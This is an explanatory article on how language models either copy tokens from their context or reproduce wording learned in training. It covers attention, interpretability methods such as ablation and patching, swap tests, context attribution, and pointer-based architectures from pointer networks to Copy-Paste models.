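# Pointing and continuing: how language models copy from their context and reproduce what they learned in training

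## How a language model produces the next token

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by repeating that prediction, adding one short piece of text each time. Some pieces repeat something already in the conversation, such as a name or number the user typed, while others are wording the model learned from the very large body of text used to train it.

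An arithmetic problem for schoolchildren shows both copying from the context and reproducing what was learned in training. A vase holds 6 roses, Mary cuts some more from her flower garden, and now the vase holds 16. How many did she cut? *Parrot Mind* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives a worked answer in seven numbered steps, which uses x for the unknown number, sets up the equation 6 + x = 16, subtracts 6 from both sides and concludes that Mary cut 10 roses. The question contains "Mary", "roses", "6" and "16", but not "So we can set up an equation", a stock phrase of worked solutions that would fit equally well in a problem about other people and objects.

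The terms *pointing* and *continuing writing* come from the same paper. Pointing means filling a gap in the answer with something from the question, and continuing writing means carrying on in wording learned from training samples. Yang and colleagues use both terms in a theory that treats an answer as a fixed template with changeable content in its gaps.

### Tokens and probabilities

Researchers call the pieces tokens. A token may be a common word, part of a rarer word, a number or a punctuation mark. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model. Other models split words differently.

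Copying a name can therefore take several predictions in a row. When Yang and colleagues replaced words in a text to see how a model's predictions changed, the substitutes broke into different numbers of tokens, so the team had to join tokens back into words to align the texts. They measured only at the first token of each word, because the start of a word usually determines the rest.

For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

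$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Suppose the model has written "6 + x =" and, for simplicity, that only three tokens can come next: "16" with a logit of 5, "10" with a logit of 2 and "6" with a logit of 1. The exponentials of these logits are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.

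Only differences between logits matter. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum and leaves

$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = e^{z_a - z_b}$$

so adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7, and adding 3 multiplies them by about 20. This will be useful later, because many parts of a model add to the same logits. One part may raise "16" because the number stands in the question while another raises it for some reason learned in training, and the output is still just "16".

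Once it has the probabilities, the program picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. (Yang and colleagues assume a single standard token at each position, and acknowledge that this simplifies what real systems do.) It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. This is autoregressive generation. In symbols, with $p$ for the prompt, $q$ for the question and $a_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of the answer, the model $\mathcal{M}$ computes

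$$\mathcal{M}(p, q, a_{1:t}) = a_{t+1}$$

According to Lincroft and colleagues, the model can draw on only two things in each run, its weights and the text in front of it, which is called its context. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training has fixed. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of whichever token actually came next in the training text. Everything the model has learned is stored in these weights. The context includes whatever the model has already written.

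That last point matters in the roses example. When the answer reaches "x = 16 - 6 = 10", the number 10 has not yet appeared anywhere, so the model cannot copy it and has to produce it from its weights, using arithmetic learned in training. One step later the answer reads "Mary cut 10 roses", and this time the model can copy the 10 from the line above, which is now part of its context.

### The residual stream

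Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps one vector for every position in the text. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at each position.

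A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their whole account of transformers on this fact. They call the running sum at a position the residual stream, and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every part of the model reads from it and writes to it. A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, layer $\ell$ does this:

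$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. When the formula is applied at every layer, the final vector equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks. Each part's output stays in the vector unless a later part cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts do this.

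After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get the logits. Apart from the rescaling, this step is linear, so a researcher can multiply what a single component wrote by the same matrix to find how much that component added to the logit of "Mary". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this calculation, which is usually called direct logit attribution. It measures only the component's direct effect and misses any effect through later layers that use what the component wrote.

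Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, in which the token vector goes straight to the unembedding. Each position has access only to its own token, so the model can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". At the last step of the rose problem, where the answer so far ends in "Therefore,", this model would have only the comma to predict from. To produce "Mary" from the earlier text, a model needs a way to move information from one position to another.

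### Attention and MLP layers

Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention layer contains multiple attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their result to the residual stream. Each head determines which positions to read from and what information to move from them.

For the first job, the head multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every position it can read by another learned matrix to get a key. The better a key matches the query, the higher that position scores. With $q_i$ for the query at position $i$, $k_j$ for the key at position $j$ and $d$ for the length of these vectors, the score is

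$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. This time it runs over positions in the text instead of tokens in the vocabulary. A head can put nearly all its weight on one position or spread it over many.

The second job uses two more learned matrices. One turns the vector at each position into a value, $v_j$. The head takes the average of the values, weighted by attention, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts this average into the vector that the head adds at the current position:

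$$\mathrm{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs are separable. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information arrives and in what form.

In the rose problem, a head at the comma after "Therefore" might have a query that matches the keys of people's names. It would then read mostly from the positions of "Mary". If its value and output matrices pass on the identity of the token at those positions, the logit of "Mary" goes up. If the name in the question were Anna, the same head, with the same weights, would raise the logit of "Anna". Induction heads are the best-understood heads that copy in roughly this way. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that came after it.

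A head that reads from "Mary" could carry the information that the name usually belongs to a woman, instead of the name itself, and so make "her" more likely. The worked answer ends by saying that Mary cut the roses "from her garden". But the question also contains "her", so the text alone doesn't show whether a model copied the pronoun or inferred it from the name.

In attention, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The last position is therefore the only one that can read the entire context, and its logits decide the next token. A head that reads from an earlier position can find only information about the text up to that point. The question first mentions Mary just before it mentions the cutting, so the vector at that first "Mary" contains nothing about who cut the roses. The model can connect her name with the cutting only at a later position.

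The MLP comes after attention in each layer and moves nothing between positions. It applies the same function to the vector at every position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, typically to four times its length. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear one, such as setting negative numbers to zero, and $W_2$ returns the result to the vector's original length. The terms $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. If attention has gathered "16", "-" and "6" at one position, an MLP there could use the combination to make "10" a more likely next token.

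Barez and colleagues write that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. Continuing also relies on attention, so attention and MLPs don't correspond exactly to pointing and continuing. To write "equation" after "So we can set up an", a model needs information from several of the preceding words, and attention has to bring it to the current position. Pointing depends on training too, because the matrices that determine where a head reads are learned weights. Researchers have also not studied the two parts equally. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied small models without MLPs, partly because they had had much less success in understanding MLPs, and they called this a major weakness of their work.

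### Ablation, patching and reading the middle layers

Researchers have to look inside the model or interfere with it to find out where a token such as "her" came from. Much of the evidence about pointing and continuing comes from three techniques.

Ablation means switching off a component, for instance by replacing its output with zeros or with its average, and observing what the model can no longer do. If removing a head makes "Mary" disappear from the answer, the model needed that head to produce the name. A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways, so another pathway may have produced the behaviour.

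Activation patching takes an internal vector from one run of the model and inserts it into another. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If a vector from the first run, placed at the same layer and position in the second, changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that vector carried enough information to produce the change. The same experiment works with two versions of the rose problem that differ only in the name.

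The third technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. In one of Lincroft and colleagues' examples, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third when applied to the vector at "Tower" in layer 20. Middle layers do not always store information in a form that the unembedding can decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that, on a sample text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper's tuned lens addresses this problem by learning a small correction for each layer. Neither lens can establish that the model uses the displayed tokens, so a researcher who sees "Mary" appear at a middle layer still needs ablation or patching to show that the answer depends on it.

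## What counts as pointing and what counts as continuing

Yang and colleagues' definition of pointing depends on a template with gaps. It allows small changes to the copied item, such as a plural ending, but leaves open how much the item can change and still count as a copy. A more general definition can be based on whether the context or the weights hold the word the model produces.

A model is pointing when the token it produces comes from a particular place in the context, and continuing when the token comes from its weights and the context serves only as a cue. Both modes use the context and the weights. When a model copies "Mary" from the question, the word comes from the context, but the model finds it using a search procedure stored in the weights. When it writes "equation" after "So we can set up an", that phrase is the cue for a word stored in the weights.

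The cue can be far back in the context. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scores three locations: the words just before the predicted token, the earlier part of the model's answer, and the prompt. For the nearest words, the method finds the longest run that also appears in the training text followed by the same token. For the prompt, it takes the five tokens that most influenced the prediction and checks whether they occurred together with the predicted token in training. A word in the prompt can therefore strongly influence the output without the model copying it, so showing that the context mattered is not enough to establish pointing.

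### The swap test

If a model copies a token from a particular place in the context, replacing that token should make the replacement appear in the output. Testing this doesn't require looking inside the model. The tester replaces the suspected source with another word of the same kind, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model again. If the word occurs more than once, the tester has to replace every copy, including any in the part of the answer the model has already written, because the model could copy from any of them.

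In pointing, replacing a word in the context changes the output to the new word. Suppose the context ends in "Paris is the capital of" and the model writes "France". If we replace "Paris" with "Rome", it writes "Italy". The output depends on the city, but this is continuing, because the city is only a cue for the country stored in the model's weights.

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) set up swaps of this kind with short facts. They gave four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a question about the capital of France, and instructed them to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what they had learned. The models answered "Paris" when the document gave Paris as the capital and "Tokyo" when it gave Tokyo. When a sentence about snow replaced the document, they answered "Paris", so the weights held the true capital and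 "Tokyo" must have come from the document.

Hamlet's line "To be, or not to be, that is the question" is a harder case because the model has learned a strong prediction for the last word in training. If we change that word to "answer" and ask the model to repeat the altered sentence exactly, then when it reaches the last word, pointing favours "answer" and continuing favours "question". The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

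| Sentence in the prompt | Model | "question" | "answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A and B | 99.5% | 0.05% |
| Altered | A | 8% | 90% |
| Altered | B | 65% | 30% |

Model A repeats the altered sentence correctly. Model B writes the memorised word, "question", but the altered word, "answer", still affected its prediction. The swap raised its probability for "answer" from 0.05% to 30%, though "question" remained more likely. This effect isn't visible from the output alone.

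A graded measure captures this better than the output does. With $C$ for the original prompt, $C'$ for the prompt after the swap and $w'$ for the inserted word, the log-probability difference is

$$D = \log p(w' \mid C') - \log p(w' \mid C)$$

With natural logarithms, $D$ is about 7.5 for model A and 6.4 for model B. It would be 0 for a model whose prediction did not depend on the quoted word. $D$ measures how strongly a model responds to the source, and it can be high even when another word is more probable than the quoted one. In the altered prompt, the odds of "answer" against "question" are about 11 to 1 in model A and roughly 1 to 2 in model B, so model A favors "answer" and model B favors "question".

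Several published measures resemble $D$. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes parts of the context and records how far the log-probability of the original response falls. The persuasion score in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) measures how far a context shifts the model's whole distribution of answers, so it would pick up the change from "France" to "Italy" as readily as a copied word. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures the shift toward a chosen target, which is closer to what the swap test needs.

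Resisting Correction, a task described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), is similar to the Hamlet experiment. Models must repeat sentences that contain something unusual, such as a famous quotation with one word changed. Larger models of the time failed more often than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), however, every model tested improved on the task when it had more computation for reasoning.

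### Formats, sums, translations and brackets

Suppose a prompt contains three solved problems, each ending in "Final result:" and a number, and the model ends its own solution the same way. Replacing the phrase with "Outcome:" in one example may not change the model's output, because the other two examples still contain "Final result:". If the researcher replaces it in all three and the model now writes "Outcome:", the model was pointing. A format can also be more general than a specific phrase. If the three examples have answers in French, the model may answer a question about the colour of blood with "rouge", even though that word isn't in the prompt. The examples cue the model to answer in French, using a word it learned in training.

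Sums are more awkward. In "16 - 6 = 10", the 16 and the 6 pass the swap test. The 10 does not, because if 18 replaces 16, a competent model writes 12 and not 18. Yang and colleagues treat "60/2=30" as a small template that a model can learn from training examples, which would make its result a case of continuing. That is plausible for sums that are common in training text. It is much less plausible for the product of two seven-digit numbers, which probably no training text contains. A model that gets the product right has the numbers from its context and a method from its weights, and neither held the result beforehand. (Yang and colleagues also sort tokens by how much the output varies when names and numbers change, but a computed number and a copied one both vary.)

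When a model translates "dog" as "chien", replacing "dog" with "cat" gives "chat". As with Rome and Italy, the French word comes from the weights and the English word is the cue. But this cue is unusually exact, because the meaning of one particular word in the context determines the output, and it would be reasonable to call this pointing at a meaning. Yang and colleagues list translation among the familiar tasks that rely on the ability to point, but a footnote excludes it from the tasks to which their template theory clearly applies. By a stricter test based on tokens, the model is pointing when it copies a name such as "Mary", which stays the same in the French sentence, but not when it writes "chien".

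A word with the plural ending that Yang and colleagues allow can come partly from the context and partly from the weights. If a prompt introduces an imaginary animal called a florp and the answer mentions "florps", the tokens that spell "florp" come from the context, while the "s", if it is a separate token, comes from the weights.

A model can use different methods to close brackets and quotation marks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, which left few enough connections to trace by hand. One task was to close a piece of text with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP detects opening marks, and another registers their type. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type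 to the current position. The information comes from one place, and changing the opening mark changes the closing one, so this is pointing or very close to it.

The model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. One attention head estimates the nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole context, and a later head applies a threshold to that estimate, so no single position holds the answer. Gao and colleagues used this description to predict that the model would wrongly omit the second bracket in longer nested lists, because the average falls as the list grows. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

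Pointing and continuing therefore don't cover every case, unless continuing means whatever isn't pointing. That definition would put a memorised line of Shakespeare in the same class as a newly calculated product. It seems better to use "continuing" only for tokens that the weights supply, and to add a third group for tokens that a model computes from material in its context. The boundary is blurred, since a model may have memorised the answer to 16 - 6 but have to work out 1,647 - 689.

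### When the context and the weights hold the same word

When a prompt quotes Hamlet's line unaltered and asks the model to repeat it, the word "question" is in the prompt and, for any large model, in the weights as well. One way to test which source the model used is to delete the quotation, keep the words the model has already written, and see whether it still writes "question". It will, because "To be, or not to be, that is the" is enough for it to recall the next word. The model may still have used the quotation when it was in the prompt, even though deleting it doesn't change the output.

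*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the mistake with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would be enough to break it. The bottle still breaks if you take away either rock, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds that neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy hadn't thrown. A model might work the same way, copying "question" as long as the quotation is there and recalling the word only after someone has removed it.

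Mueller's example from language models is Pythia-70M, a small model that writes "4" after a list numbered 1, 2, 3. Earlier research had traced the "4" to two mechanisms, one that produces the next item in a sequence and another that copies items from lists in the same context. Mueller recommends testing a suspected cause both by removing it where it is present and by inserting it where it is absent. A swap does some of each, since it removes one word and inserts another.

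According to Mueller, several causes in a network usually add together, so each still has a measurable effect. A poor measure can make that effect hard to see. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deleting the quotation lowers the probability of "question" from 99.5% to 97%. The odds fall by a factor of six, from 199 to 1 to about 32 to 1, but the log-probability falls by less than 0.03. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the log-odds scale to estimate how much each part of a context contributes because log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit.

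The two modes exclude each other for some tokens. A made-up name can only come from the context, and a memorised line that doesn't appear in the prompt can only come from the weights. When a word is available from both the context and the weights, both can add to its logit at the same step, and the only way to divide the credit may be by how much each added. Some models compute an explicit probability of copying for every token, but ordinary transformers don't. The two contributions seem to be partly separable. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) could push models from recall to copying and back by altering their internal vectors, though copying was easier to induce.

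Overdetermined tokens make it hard to tell whether a chatbot used the documents it received. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which looks for the parts of a context that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for the parts that support it. A sentence can fully support an answer and still get a contributive score near zero because the model had already learned the fact in training. A low score can also mean that the sentence is irrelevant.

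In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measured how serious this is. They trained three existing models further on a set of cybersecurity texts. The models then answered questions with six passages in the context, three from those texts and three from texts left out of that training. Four attribution methods scored the passages, and the team converted the scores into guesses about which passages the weights also covered. About half the guesses were right, as expected by chance, and the best method reached 52%. The extra training also changed which passages the methods ranked highest.

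These results count against removal tests, but the experiment's labels record only whether the weights could have supplied the knowledge. A model can still use a passage in its context that it has also memorised, so some of the guesses marked wrong may have correctly described what the model did.

If a researcher replaces "Paris" with "Tokyo" in a document and the model answers "Tokyo", the model can take a capital from the document. But its earlier answer, "Paris", may still have come from its weights even though the original document also contained it, because a model may handle a conflict between the document and its weights differently from agreement.

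### Looking inside the model for the source

When context and memory agree, the output looks the same whichever one supplied it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, name the problem in their title and look for a sign of memory in the model's internal vectors. They run the model twice, with a passage in the context and without it, and compare the vectors at the last position. In each selected layer $\ell$ they compute

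$$\mathrm{LTS}_\ell = \langle h^c_\ell - h^0_\ell,\, v_\ell \rangle$$

where $h^c_\ell$ is the vector with the passage, $h^0_\ell$ the vector without it, and $v_\ell$ the direction along which such differences vary most. The result is one number per layer for how far the passage moved the model along that direction. A simple classifier then uses these numbers, together with some features of the output, to guess whether the passage was in the model's training data.

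The main experiment used 250 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each and nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Yu and colleagues report AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen "seen" passage above a randomly chosen "unseen" one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.84. Standard methods, which use only the probability the model assigns to the text, scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Nearly all of the signal came from the internal vectors, and leaving out the output features changed the mean by less than 0.01. Comparing passages on similar topics changed the AUC by less than 0.06 in the three models the team checked.

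These numbers call for caution. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 20, 2017, and the "unseen" ones from after February 1, 2018. But the models date from about 2024, and their training data very probably includes Wikipedia pages from after 2018. If so, the classifier may have learned to tell older passages from newer ones. On another dataset, MIMIR, its scores were at chance, between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR's two groups coming from different sources, but such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart. On a third dataset, made of books, the scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.97, so the method does detect some difference between the groups, though it may not be memory.

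Even with perfect labels, the method would detect only whether a model had been trained on a passage, not whether it relied on memory when it wrote a particular sentence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe exposure as making recall possible, and call for experiments in which researchers know the true source of each output.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built examples of that kind. For each Wikipedia passage, they picked a name and checked whether the model could produce it without the passage. If it could, they removed the name so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors then distinguished recall from reading with a score (macro-$F_1$) of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only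 the text of the passages scored about 0.65, so wording explains part of the result but not most of it.

Brink and colleagues then asked the model questions it could answer from either memory or the passage, and their classifier labelled 87.1% of the answers as coming from the context. That fits a preference for pointing when both sources are available, but nobody knows the true source of these answers, so the figure is reliable only if a classifier trained on clear cases also works on mixed ones. One of their checks gives some reason to doubt this. When they put the correct answer into an unrelated passage, where it should have been useless, the classifier's score fell to 0.72. The wording may have caused the classifier to err, or the model may sometimes have copied the word from the unrelated passage.

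Afendulev and colleagues asked models that had just answered "Paris" whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. The models answered "the document" when it supported the answer and "own knowledge" when it was irrelevant. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered "Paris" never changed this reply. The team then copied internal vectors, the stored keys and values for the question and the answer, from one run into another, leaving the words and the document unchanged. The reply then matched the run the vectors came from every time, in all four models. So the internal state for the same word "Paris" depends on the document that came before it.

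That state might reflect only whether a supporting document was present, not whether the model used it, and Afendulev and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They did find that the state is linked to use. They calculated the average difference in stored values between the two kinds of run, then added or subtracted it while two of the models were answering questions whose documents contained a false fact. Shifting the values toward memory changed 71% of one model's answers and 51% of the other's from the document's word to the remembered one, even though the models had been told to follow the document.

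## Models with a separate output for pointing

Copying is easier to trace in some models than in an ordinary transformer. These models have a second output that gives probability only to words already in the context, and a number called a gate that sets how much each output counts. A researcher can therefore read off how much of a word's probability came from the copying output.

### From pointer networks to the pointer-generator

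The idea comes from a geometry problem. In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) trained a neural network to read a list of points and pick out the ones on the outer boundary. The answer is a list of positions in the input, so the number of possible outputs grows with the number of points. A network with a fixed vocabulary would need new training for each size. Networks of the time used attention only to average the vectors at the input positions, whereas Vinyals and colleagues used the attention weights directly as the output probabilities. With 50 points, their network found the exact boundary 72.6% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a network with ordinary attention.

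A pure pointer network can't write a word that is missing from its input, which makes it useless as a language model on its own. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, therefore combined a pointer with a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and stores what it has read in a vector of fixed size. If a text introduces a rare name and uses it again two paragraphs later, a recurrent network has to preserve the name in that vector through every step in between. A pointer can go straight back to it. The combined model mixes the two outputs:

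$$p(v) = (1-g)\,p_{\text{vocab}}(v) + g \sum_{i:\,x_i = v} a_i$$

Here $p_{\text{vocab}}$ is the ordinary output, $a_i$ is the pointer's attention weight on position $i$, $x_i$ is the token at that position, and $g$ is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on the pointer. (Merity and colleagues define their gate as the weight on the ordinary output instead.) The sum runs over every earlier position that holds the token $v$, so a name that occurs twice receives the attention weight from both positions.

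Suppose the gate is 0.6, the ordinary output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.02, and the pointer puts 0.5 of its attention on one "Mary" and 0.3 on another. Then

$$p(\text{Mary}) = 0.4 \times 0.02 + 0.6 \times (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.008 + 0.48 = 0.488$$

and the pointer supplied 0.48 of the 0.488, or about 98%. That is much more than the gate's 0.6. At the same step, a word with 0.5 from the ordinary output and 0.01 from the pointer would get 0.2 + 0.006, with only about 3% from the pointer. So the gate alone doesn't show where a particular word came from, but the gate and the two outputs together do. The split is exact because the two parts add up as probabilities, whereas contributions inside an ordinary transformer add up as logits.

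The "sentinel" in the title is an extra item in the list of positions the pointer can choose from. Any attention it receives goes to the ordinary output, so the ordinary output competes with every earlier word. The model set a record on a standard test of the time with a perplexity of 70.9. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. At 70.9, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 71 equally likely words.

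*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) used the same kind of mixture to summarise news articles. Its pointer-generator computes the gate separately, from the network's current state, and adds only 1,153 parameters to a network of 21.5 million. Without the pointer, the network could not write the name of Muhammadu Buhari, the winner of Nigeria's presidential election, because the name was not in its 50,000-word vocabulary. It also replaced the rare word "thwart" with "destabilize", so in its summary Buhari's government planned to destabilize the economy. The pointer-generator copied both the name and "thwart" correctly.

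The average weight on copying fell from about 0.70 to 0.47 during training, but it was 0.83 when the trained network summarised new articles. According to See and colleagues, this happens because the network is always given the previous words of a human-written summary in training, but has only its own previous words in use. Boutkan (2019), in *Point-less*, suspects that the network also comes to rely on the pointer early in training, which leaves the ordinary output undertrained.

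### When a summariser copies

Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, recorded the pointer-generator's gate for every word of its summaries. They used the model See and colleagues had trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose human summaries stay close to the text. They also trained a second model on XSum, where each news article's opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. The average weight on copying was 0.80 for the first model and 0.17 for the second, so the amount of copying depended heavily on the summaries used in training.

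In the CNN and Daily Mail model, the part of speech of a word explained 59% of the variation in the gate. The weight on copying was highest for currency signs, proper nouns and other items that a summary can't safely reword. It was lowest at the ends of sentences, where it averaged 0.085. The model mostly copied sentences and used its ordinary output to cut them short with a full stop. The XSum model instead wrote most words through its ordinary output and used the pointer for names, such as a rollercoaster called the Smiler, and for the start of quotations. In both models the gate tended to favour whichever output was more certain.

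Wilber and colleagues also forced the CNN and Daily Mail model to use its ordinary output more. In a summary about the footballer Raheem Sterling, a moderate increase made a harmless change, from "contract" to "deal". With the pointer switched off completely, the summary added a match between Manchester United and Manchester City that was not in the article, and ended with an invitation to click for the latest Premier League news. Sentences like these are common in football reports, so the model had probably learned them in training. The XSum model made a similar mistake when it wrote that firefighters "are continuing to search" for a man after a rollercoaster rescue that was already over. Wilber and colleagues suspect this phrase was common in its training articles.

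### Why transformers did without pointers

Transformers can copy with their ordinary attention heads. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* that pointers seemed redundant and that leading pretrained models rarely used them.

In an experiment with a virtual assistant, a pretrained transformer gained much less from a pointer than a recurrent network did. In *Sound Natural*, Einolghozati, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained models to turn a request such as "Tell Jo I will be on time" into the message to send. When the message needed no rewording, the recurrent network got 62.3% of messages exactly right without a pointer and 96.6% with one. BART, the pretrained transformer, got 95.5% without a pointer and 96.9% with one. BART already had a well-trained output and at first did not use the new, untrained pointer. To get even this small gain,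 the team had to start the pointer from BART's existing attention weights and penalise the model for not using it on words it could have copied.

Chang and colleagues found that pointers still improved GPT-2, an early transformer language model, mostly by easing a limit on the probabilities it can express rather than by giving it a better way to look back. Suppose a story has mentioned a king and a woman, and either could be the next word. GPT-2 must represent this with a single vector close to the learned vectors for "king" and "woman". But "queen" and "man" lie between those two, so they get high scores too. This is an example of the softmax bottleneck: the final vector has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, which limits the combinations of probabilities it can express. A pointer avoids the problem because it can only choose words from the story, which doesn't contain "queen"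 or "man". Adding a second vector used only to score words already in the context also avoids it, and is simpler because it needs no attention to earlier positions. On Wikipedia text, the second vector lowered the perplexity of the small GPT-2 from 24.1 to 23.6, and a pointer lowered it to 23.7.

### Copy-Paste Language Models

Chang and colleagues added their outputs to models that had already been trained. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained transformers with a pointer from the start. In FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, they found that about 60% of tokens appear earlier in the same context of about 4,000 tokens. This is an upper limit on how much could be copied, since it includes repeats of common tokens such as "the" and commas.

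A Copy-Paste model runs as an ordinary transformer up to its last layer. The pointer then works like one more attention head, with queries and keys computed from the final vectors, and its attention weights go into the mixture formula. To decide when to use the pointer, the model has an extra entry in its vocabulary, a copy token that never appears in any text. The probability $c$ that the ordinary output gives this token is the model's initial weight on copying. The pointer can hand some of that weight back. Its list of positions includes a "sink" that corresponds to no token, and the share $s$ of its attention that falls on the sink returns to the ordinary output. The gate is therefore

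$$g = c\,(1-s)$$

If the copy token has a probability of 0.8 and the sink takes a quarter of the attention, the gate is 0.6, as in the "Mary" example.

The model is trained on the usual objective, without labels for which tokens to copy, so it learns to open the gate where the pointer predicts the next token better than the ordinary output does. In a model with 135 million parameters, $c$ averaged 0.21, $s$ averaged 0.57, and the gate averaged only 0.09, so most repeated tokens must still have come through the ordinary output.

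Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the largest on 200 billion tokens. Some had full attention, in which every layer can read the whole context. Others had a sliding window that limited each layer to the last 256 tokens, and hybrids mixed the two kinds of layer. The pointer could always reach the whole context. The table gives perplexities for the models with 135 million parameters, averaged over three training runs, and retrieval scores for those with 1.7 billion.

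| Attention | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, Copy-Paste | Retrieval, ordinary | Retrieval, Copy-Paste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.33 | 15.83 | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Hybrid | 16.37 | 15.84 | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| Sliding window | 16.89 | 16.02 | 14.3% | 99.4% |

The improvements in perplexity are small but far larger than the differences between training runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the pointer lowered perplexity on FineWeb-Edu from 9.17 to 9.06 with full attention and from 9.65 to 9.24 with the sliding window. After further training on instructions, the Copy-Paste models also scored 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on average in mathematics, coding and following instructions. Training the largest models with the pointer took about 3% more compute. The pointer's exact design made little difference. A gate like that of the 2017 pointer-generator gave a perplexity of 15.94 at the smallest size,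 nearly as good as the copy token and sink.

To test retrieval, Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit "magic number" in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and asked the model for it. The ordinary sliding-window model found the number only when it was within the last 256 tokens, while the same kind of model with the pointer found it almost everywhere. The full-attention models failed completely from 16,000 tokens on, with or without the pointer. Finding a number is easier than reasoning about what a text says. On BABILong, which scatters the facts needed for an answer through a long text, the sliding-window model scored 8.4% with the pointer and 5.2% without it at 4,000 tokens.

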